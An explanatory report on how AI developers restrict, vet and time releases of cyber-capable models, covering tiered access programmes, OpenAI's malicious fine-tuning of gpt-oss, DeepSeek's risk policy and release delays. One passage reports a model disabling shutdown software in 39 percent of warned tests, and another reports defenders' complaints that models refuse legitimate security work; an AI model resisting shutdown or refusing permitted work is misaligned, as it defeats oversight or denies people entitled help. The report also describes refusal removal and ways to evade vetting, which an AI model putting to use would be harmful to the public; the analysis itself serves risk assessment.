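OpenAI has put more effort into checking large numbers of users than into choosing partners. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and in April set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The company prefers objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and wants to automate the checks.

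OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares what each access level allowed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote one for verified defenders, who could use it to check a repair, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, also prepared the live attack. That group needed this ability because professional testers attack clients' real systems with permission.

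In August OpenAI reorganised the levels under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced requests for ordinary users and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent with Red. Blue therefore barely helps with advanced attack techniques, though it may help a lot with everyday work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in.

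For both levels, OpenAI requires proof of identity, secure accounts and legal statements about the intended use, and it monitors what users do. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a device that stops a thief from logging in with only a stolen password.

### GPT-6 Astra's public and restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but restricted one of its abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

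Organisations in the Daybreak programme received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public can use it for writing, research and programming, but OpenAI initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and critical infrastructure companies, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue after watching how the model performed for these testers.

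Both groups use the same model, so the split depends on the safeguards that keep public users away from the restricted functions. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to handle the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

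### Whether restriction protects the defenders' lead

Supporters of restriction argue that public release would give attackers powerful tools while thousands of known flaws remain unfixed. Willison (2026), an independent developer who is often sceptical of AI companies' security claims, accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day Mythos Preview appeared. Critics reply that most defenders never receive the restricted tools, and that the head start is wasted if attackers obtain similar models before those defenders can act.

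The complaint continued as the programmes grew. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were still frequently refusing many defenders' requests. In November, some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

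The benefit of wider access depends on who can make the repairs. If volunteers can repair 100 flaws a month in a set of open-source projects and outsiders report 300, then 1,200 known flaws will be waiting after six months. Letting more people search for flaws would only lengthen the queue. The Glasswing figures suggest that many open-source projects are in this position, which favours restricting access, or at least spending more on repairs than on new searches.

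Companies that search their own code are in a better position because they can repair the flaws they find. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that used the publicly available Opus 4.7, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That count includes minor flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75 repairs of serious flaws in open-source projects. The count still supports the critics' view that companies outside the vetted group could make good use of strong tools, and it shows they can do a lot with weaker public ones.

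An AI developer can also write the repairs itself. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spent $1.2 million using its new GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 per flaw. If the patches are good, open-source maintainers get much of the benefit of a restricted model without having to run it, although they still have to review the changes.

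### Who is left out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners in June were one in a thousand of them. Choosing large suppliers first makes sense because their fixes reach billions of people, but it does less for a hospital that runs its own unusual software or a town whose equipment maker has gone out of business.

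Identity checks give more people access but exclude some for reasons unrelated to risk. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for her. Some organisations can't let an AI developer keep records of their work, but Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and OpenAI may limit access for customers whose use it can't see. OpenAI also may not know who is using its models through another company's platform, or what they are doing.

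Developers try to reach these defenders in other ways. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds OpenAI's cyber models into security companies' products, so that those companies' customers benefit without applying for access themselves. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Outside the United States, OpenAI has given access to NATO, ENISA and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and the manufacturer repaired them. These programmes mostly favour countries on good terms with the American government, though attackers exploit the same software everywhere.

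### How attackers get past vetting

Vetting is much better at establishing who users are than what they intend. An attacker can buy or steal an approved account, invent a company, bribe someone at a partner, or apply honestly and then misuse the model. An attacker can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look like ordinary defensive work. Amateurs will probably fail at most of this, while an OC2 professional may be able to afford a false identity. A state running an OC4 operation can set up a real security company with real customers and wait a year before misusing the model.

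Anthropic says three Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. If that is right, users have already evaded access checks on a large scale. Those were ordinary accounts, so the case is weaker evidence about programmes with closer checks.

More partners also mean more ways for access to leak. If each partner independently has a 0.5 percent chance a year of letting an attacker in, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 22 percent with 50 partners and 63 percent with 200. With several thousand users, the developer should assume that some attackers have access. It then has to rely on noticing misuse quickly and limiting what each access level allows, which is a good reason to reserve the most dangerous functions for the smallest group.

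Leaked access is easier to contain than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account and the attacker keeps only the answers he has already received. Those answers may include a software flaw that nobody has fixed, so the developer should keep records of what the account asked for so that it can warn the software's maintainers.

### Choosing the assistant's first users

The invented assistant's developer already knows the users in the staff pilot. It needs to remove their access when they leave or change jobs, and watch for employees who suddenly start collecting documents unrelated to their work.

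The developer could give everyone the ordinary assistant but let only businesses that prove their identity send letters in bulk. Most people never send 500 letters at once, so the restriction would barely affect honest users, while a fraudster would first have to acquire a convincing business. Some defenders may need more than the public version offers, such as a bank's security team that wants the assistant to write realistic fraudulent emails for training staff. The developer could allow this for verified teams and limit delivery to the bank's own addresses, so that a stolen account would be of little use against the public.

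The foreign ministry's security office is better placed than the developer to decide which officials may use the assistant, because it knows their duties and clearances. It should approve them individually and review the list regularly. Neither precaution helps if the developer's government cuts off foreign users, as the American government did in June. A ministry that buys its assistant from another country needs a way to keep working if access ends overnight, even if that only means officials can still search the archive themselves.

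## Releasing weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model. It can't close a downloader's account, watch what people do with their copies, or fix the safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, it turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model was eventually withdrawn, but too late, and that copies still circulate widely.

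The developer therefore makes one decision that has to hold against every future attacker. In the fraud example, a month without working safeguards cost the amateurs' victims about $133,000 extra. Once the weights are published, the developer can't restore the safeguards, and over three years the extra harm would reach $4.8 million even if the amateurs learned nothing new. They probably would learn, because training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so an old model can become more useful to an attacker than it was at release.

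Publication also changes which attacker the developer should plan for. Training a model to stop refusing takes some skill, but once one person has done it and shared the result, an amateur only has to download it. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. The developer should therefore assess what the model could do after being modified by the most capable person likely to share a copy. Open-weight developers had usually reported how often the model refuses dangerous requests as shipped, which doesn't measure this.

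### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to answer this question before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose.

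The researchers assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The budget is above RAND's limit for OC3, and the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

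The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it whenever it complied with an unsafe request. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions in which it had to find errors deliberately inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. The model had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

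They compared the results with those of o3, which was available only through OpenAI's service, and in biology also with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
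|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Usually the best, but often only slightly | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions |
| Biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser | Not part of the main comparison |
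| Hacking challenges and simulated networks | Never better | Not compared | No measured baseline |

The gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model had never refused a test request and the browser provided useful information only 4 percent of the time. The trained model failed mainly because of general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. Like o3, it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

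### The reasons for release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could train the model to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

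The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it doesn't establish a true worst case. The training sets were small and the software around the model was simple. The researchers also did not restore the hazardous biological texts that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, which an attacker with enough money might do. Most of the tests measured harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. The model was also close to the High threshold it was meant to stay below, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

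The comparison with rivals was also uneven, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models malicious training. Gpt-oss's lead over them was therefore probably smaller than it appears, which supports the release. For the same reason, models already in circulation may have been more dangerous than their scores reflected.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Attackers who download a model's weights can run it without a service's filters, so any lasting protection has to be part of the weights. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by cutting several biological datasets in its training material roughly in half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Removing more material might work better, but it could also make the model less useful to honest biologists.

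Another approach is to make weights tamper-resistant, so that further training can't easily restore dangerous behaviour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still describes this as one of the central unsolved problems. An attacker can fine-tune a model, change its internal signals while it runs, merge it with another model, or train a new model on its answers, and current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these attacks. The attacker can also practise in private against a target that never changes, as the Go researchers did.

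Under the framework, worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning is a necessary step before release. Few developers have published anything close to it. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from Actualno, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with published safety test results of any kind.

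Outside tests fill some of the gap but often measure something other than misuse. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests in which it was warned of the shutdown, but in only 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A company deploying the model can use this result to write better instructions. The result provides little evidence about misuse, because Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and did not retrain the model as an attacker could.

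### DeepSeek's three levels

Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Developers therefore write their own rules. DeepSeek published no safety tests with its V3.2 model in December 2025. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy, in which it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but stated when it would withhold them.

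The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing models and assigns one of three levels. The table is based on Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
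|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A comparison with "red lines", strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after download), consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No publication unless the comparison shows a documented safety margin below the red line, plus the committee's approval |

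The levels apply to each area separately, so a model with unremarkable overall scores could still reach L3 in hacking. This matters because DeepSeek's models usually trail the frontier overall. CAISI, an American government testing centre, estimated in April that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's own service does not include permission to publish it.

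DeepSeek also says it will test every model intended for download without the filters that protect its service. This is more realistic than testing the public chatbot but weaker than OpenAI's test, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The policy also covers whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so. Distinguishing ability from tendency helps predict accidents among honest users, but it offers much less reassurance about misuse, since an attacker can train the tendency into his copy.

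The red lines come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. They take account of where people will use the model, who poses the threat and what the model would enable those actors to do. DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and departments including safety, law and product. It can also invite outside experts. But DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so the public would have to take the company's word that a margin exists.

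It isn't clear whether the policy is in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. Guancha used copies that readers had saved.

Alibaba and Tencent have tried to keep publishing advanced models but make them less dangerous by reducing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. If an ability is really missing from the weights, no jailbreak can bring it out. But an attacker may be able to train it back in, and only a test like OpenAI's would show how much that costs. Withholding the weights prevents this, but a company may withhold them for other reasons. Alibaba had released three closed models by April 2026, and Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, attributes the pressure to close models to the cost of training and running them.

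### Measuring against what attackers already have

OpenAI and DeepSeek both rely partly on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. If criminals can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one barely hinders them, and honest users lose access to it. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

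The weakness of the argument is that small additions accumulate, as they did for the ten developers who each stayed under the harm limit. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning at the end of their study and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, and five developers each publish a model that scores 5 points higher than the last. A fixed ceiling of 70 would allow the first four releases and stop the fifth.

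DeepSeek's policy requires it to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model, but its levels are relative to other models. If the best open-weight model scores 50 and the frontier is at 70, a new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is at L2. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer has to be compared with the red lines, although it is just as dangerous. DeepSeek could still stop the release under its general rule against unacceptable risks. Comparing every model with the red lines, whatever competitors have published, would be safer.

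The baseline also matters. A closed model can score the same as an open one and still be less useful to an attacker, who has to get past its filters and may lose his account halfway through a project. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, which would give attackers more help than most of them could get from the real o3. The comparison therefore shows how capable gpt-oss is but understates what an attacker gains from a permanent private copy. An open-weight model that attackers already have is the fairer baseline for marginal risk.

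Low marginal risk is a good reason to publish a model that is clearly weaker than others already in circulation, but a poor reason to publish one that would be the strongest open-weight model in a dangerous field, even by a small margin. That release would become the baseline the next developer uses to measure marginal risk.

### What openness offers in return

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders check a model's behaviour, keep data under the user's control and reduce dependence on any single supplier. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, makes the same point about outside checks in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Researchers can't examine closed models in some ways because they have limited access to the models' inner workings. But some audits can be done without the weights, as Fangcun's test through DeepSeek's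 public service shows. A developer could also give the weights only to a few vetted laboratories, which would avoid handing every attacker a copy but leave the risk that a laboratory leaks them.

Local control is harder to replace. Thorbecke mentions Singapore's government AI projects and university laboratories in developing countries among the users of Alibaba's Qwen models. These users can adapt a model to their needs and keep using it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. Even paying customers had no such protection when the American government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

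Supporters also expect wide access to strengthen defence, since more people can search for flaws and repair them. Zhang doubts this will be enough, because an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers most want to reach. Early surveys of experts suggest that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. The defensive case for release is therefore strongest when a model helps people repair software as much as it helps them break in. Developers could measure both abilities before release.

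### Publishing the assistant

If amateurs have no good alternative to the hypothetical email assistant, publishing its weights would push their added harm over the developer's limit, just as a thief posting the weights online would. But if another open-weight model already gave them 3.2 of the 3.7 percentage points that the unprotected assistant adds to their chance of success, publication would add only 0.5 points, or $250,000 in harm a year. The developer would still need to test how much better at writing fraudulent letters the assistant could become if a professional trained it further, and count the professionals' victims too.

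Publishing the weights would also affect people who never download the model. An attacker could test hostile emails on a private copy until one worked, then send it to users of the public service, and the developer would see none of the failed attempts. The staff pilot would lose some of its protection for the same reason.

The foreign ministry may want its own copy for secrecy and in case foreign users lose access, but neither reason requires the weights to be public. A private copy would give it the same independence, provided the contract let it keep the copy. Foreign intelligence services would then have to steal the model before they could practice attacking it. If the ministry chose a published model, it could train its own version and keep that secret, but some attacks developed on the original would probably work on its version too.

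## Setting the pace and reopening the decision

After testing, securing and limiting a system, a deployer still has to decide when to release it. A delay gives the deployer time to repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, but in the meantime a rival company may win the customers, or a rival state may put a similar system to work first. The same foreign government can be both attacker and rival. Its intelligence service will attack the ministry's email assistant as soon as officials start using it, while its diplomats may already be using their own assistant to prepare for negotiations faster.

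### When another week of delay pays

A delay is worth continuing as long as the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it gives up. That benefit includes any protection the system would give defenders. Deployers can easily overlook this protection, because people who lose money to fraud rarely know that an unreleased product would have warned them.

The rule is simplest for an online service that the developer can go on repairing after launch. If repairs proceed at the same speed either way, the developer should wait another week while

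h > u + d.

Here h is the harm the current version would add that week, u is its value to ordinary users, and d is the harm it would prevent by helping defenders.

In the fraud example, amateurs, professionals and gangs together added $2.9 million of harm a year with the original safeguards, or about $56,000 a week. Suppose the developer is now working on limits for bulk letters and better account checks, which reduce the harm every two weeks. The assistant would save its users $30,000 worth of work a week and prevent $10,000 in losses by warning them about fraudulent mail. All of these numbers are invented.

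| Weeks of delay | Harm avoided per week | Benefit forgone per week | Net gain over the two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $56,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| 3 and 4 | $46,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| 5 and 6 | $36,000 | $40,000 | −$8,000 |
| 7 and 8 | $28,000 | $40,000 | −$24,000 |

By this calculation the developer should launch after four weeks. If it left out the $10,000 of protection, it would wait six.

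The version available after four weeks would still add about $1.87 million of harm a year, which is over the developer's limit of $1.5 million. Two more weeks of work would bring it under the limit, at a small net cost of $8,000. That figure combines gains and losses that fall on different people, since users get most of the benefit and strangers lose money to fraud. The limit protects those strangers, so the developer should keep to it and wait the extra two weeks.

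Publishing the weights justifies a longer delay, because later repairs don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. If one more week of work would lower the harm by $1,000 a week for three years, it would prevent $156,000 of harm, nearly four times the benefit lost by waiting. This estimate holds only if attackers can't undo the repair by training their copies.

### How long restriction can help

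Delaying a release prevents less harm as attackers find comparable help elsewhere, especially in open-weight models. A delay or restricted release can therefore help only for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model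 almost seven months older.

The newest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 with closed models in October. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. Even a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

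If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind the leading closed models, people will be able to download one that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. It may also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as the other two.

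Defenders can't spend all of that time looking for flaws, because they must also write fixes and get users to install them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, well within the budget of an OC2 professional. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users have installed it. If maintainers need two months to write fixes and users need another month to install them, a six-month head start leaves only three months for finding flaws.

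### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, so the review comes before a vetted release as well as a public one.

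According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government makes its decision using classified tests of cyber ability, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) still advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

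R&D World (2026) reports that the review period had come down from 90 days. It also cites a tracker that found a median gap of 49 days between a leading developer's major releases in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would take up more than 60 percent of the current gap if it began only after the developer had finished its own tests, but it might add no delay if both sets of tests ran at the same time.

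The review also affects developers unevenly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework apparently does not cover open-source models so far. The developer of a closed model might wait a month, while the developer of a downloadable model could release it immediately, even though nobody can reverse that release.

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but the government intervened in two releases before then. Ten days after the order, it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off for all users. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had seen a competitor lose two products that month. It gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according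 to The Indian Express. The administration approved a wider launch after more testing and meetings with the company, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, about two weeks after the limited preview.

A short wait for tests is worthwhile if the expected harm they prevent exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose the email assistant's known risks are already small, so that a 30-day review would forgo about $171,000 of benefit. If the review had a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that would cause $5 million of harm, it would save $250,000 on average, so the developer should wait. With a 2 percent chance, the expected saving would be $100,000, less than the benefit lost. A review saves nothing if the developer would release the same version on the same terms regardless of the findings.

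### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic announced several voluntary measures on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei calls a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. It also moved pretraining, the initial stage of building its next model, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied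 with its progress by January.

Some news reports merge the release pause and the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the public release of the latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the two separately.

The distinction matters because the measures protect against different attackers. Classifiers hinder people who misuse a model through an account, so Anthropic can improve the classifiers at any time before those people get access. A thief can steal a model that no customer has used, so Anthropic has to have protection ready before training produces the weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed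 more than 18,000 internal security issues, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

Anthropic also treated its own models as possible insider threats. It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, under an experimental rule, the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

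The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic could answer part of the objection by recording in advance which security and alignment results would end the delay, and letting the outside evaluators already working inside the company confirm them.

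### The case for hurrying

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that waits alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow the field together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces their letter, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

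A delay can reduce a developer's revenue without much loss to the public. If most of the email assistant's intended users choose a rival's similar product during the delay, they lose little. The benefit forgone might fall from $40,000 a week to $10,000, which would favour a longer delay. But fraudsters can use the rival's product too, so the delay would also prevent less harm, and might prevent none if the rival had weaker safeguards.

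The case for speed is stronger between states. Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Military planners can argue that they don't control their opponent's timetable. If an enemy's system finds targets or moves supplies faster, a force that waits for a more reliable system may lose before that system arrives. The Indian Express reports that Chinese authorities feared the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos model against them. Each government can therefore treat the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

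A rival can change the foreign ministry's decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one more month of testing would reduce the chance of a leak from the archive by 1 percentage point. If a leak would cost $30 million, the extra testing is worth $300,000. Officials would lose $200,000 worth of help by waiting, so the ministry should wait. If opposing negotiators already had such an assistant, and the disadvantage cost the ministry another $150,000 a month, waiting would cost $350,000 and the ministry should deploy without the extra testing.

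That conclusion could reverse again if the rival were also the most likely attacker. A leak to the opposing negotiators might cost $50 million, which would make the month of testing worth $500,000. An assistant that the other side can manipulate may be worse than no assistant. Military planners face the same problem, because rushing a system into use helps an enemy that learns to fool it.

Critics also doubt that an American delay would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese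 developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change.

Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. Anthropic's postponed training also slows its own progress, while its release pause mainly withholds models that others could learn from. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

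These answers depend on keeping unreleased models secret. If a Chinese intelligence service stole an unreleased model's weights, delaying the release would keep the model from American customers but not from China. A developer that plans a long delay therefore needs strong security throughout.

### How fast attackers' tools improve

A decision can go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

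With a doubling time of D months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. Over a year, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 under the first estimate and 5.9 under the second. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

All these figures are rough. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. It also limited how much text the models could process, which lowered their scores. But completing longer tasks in a test doesn't translate directly into more successful attacks on networks with alert defenders.

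In December, AISI reported results from a harder test, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months preparing the test and saw no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow. A company whose similar network withstood GPT-5.6 Sol in July could have been somewhat reassured, but GPT-6 Astra appeared only two months later.

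GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would cover five such runs. The amateur couldn't simply buy them, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that customers face, but could run an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards.

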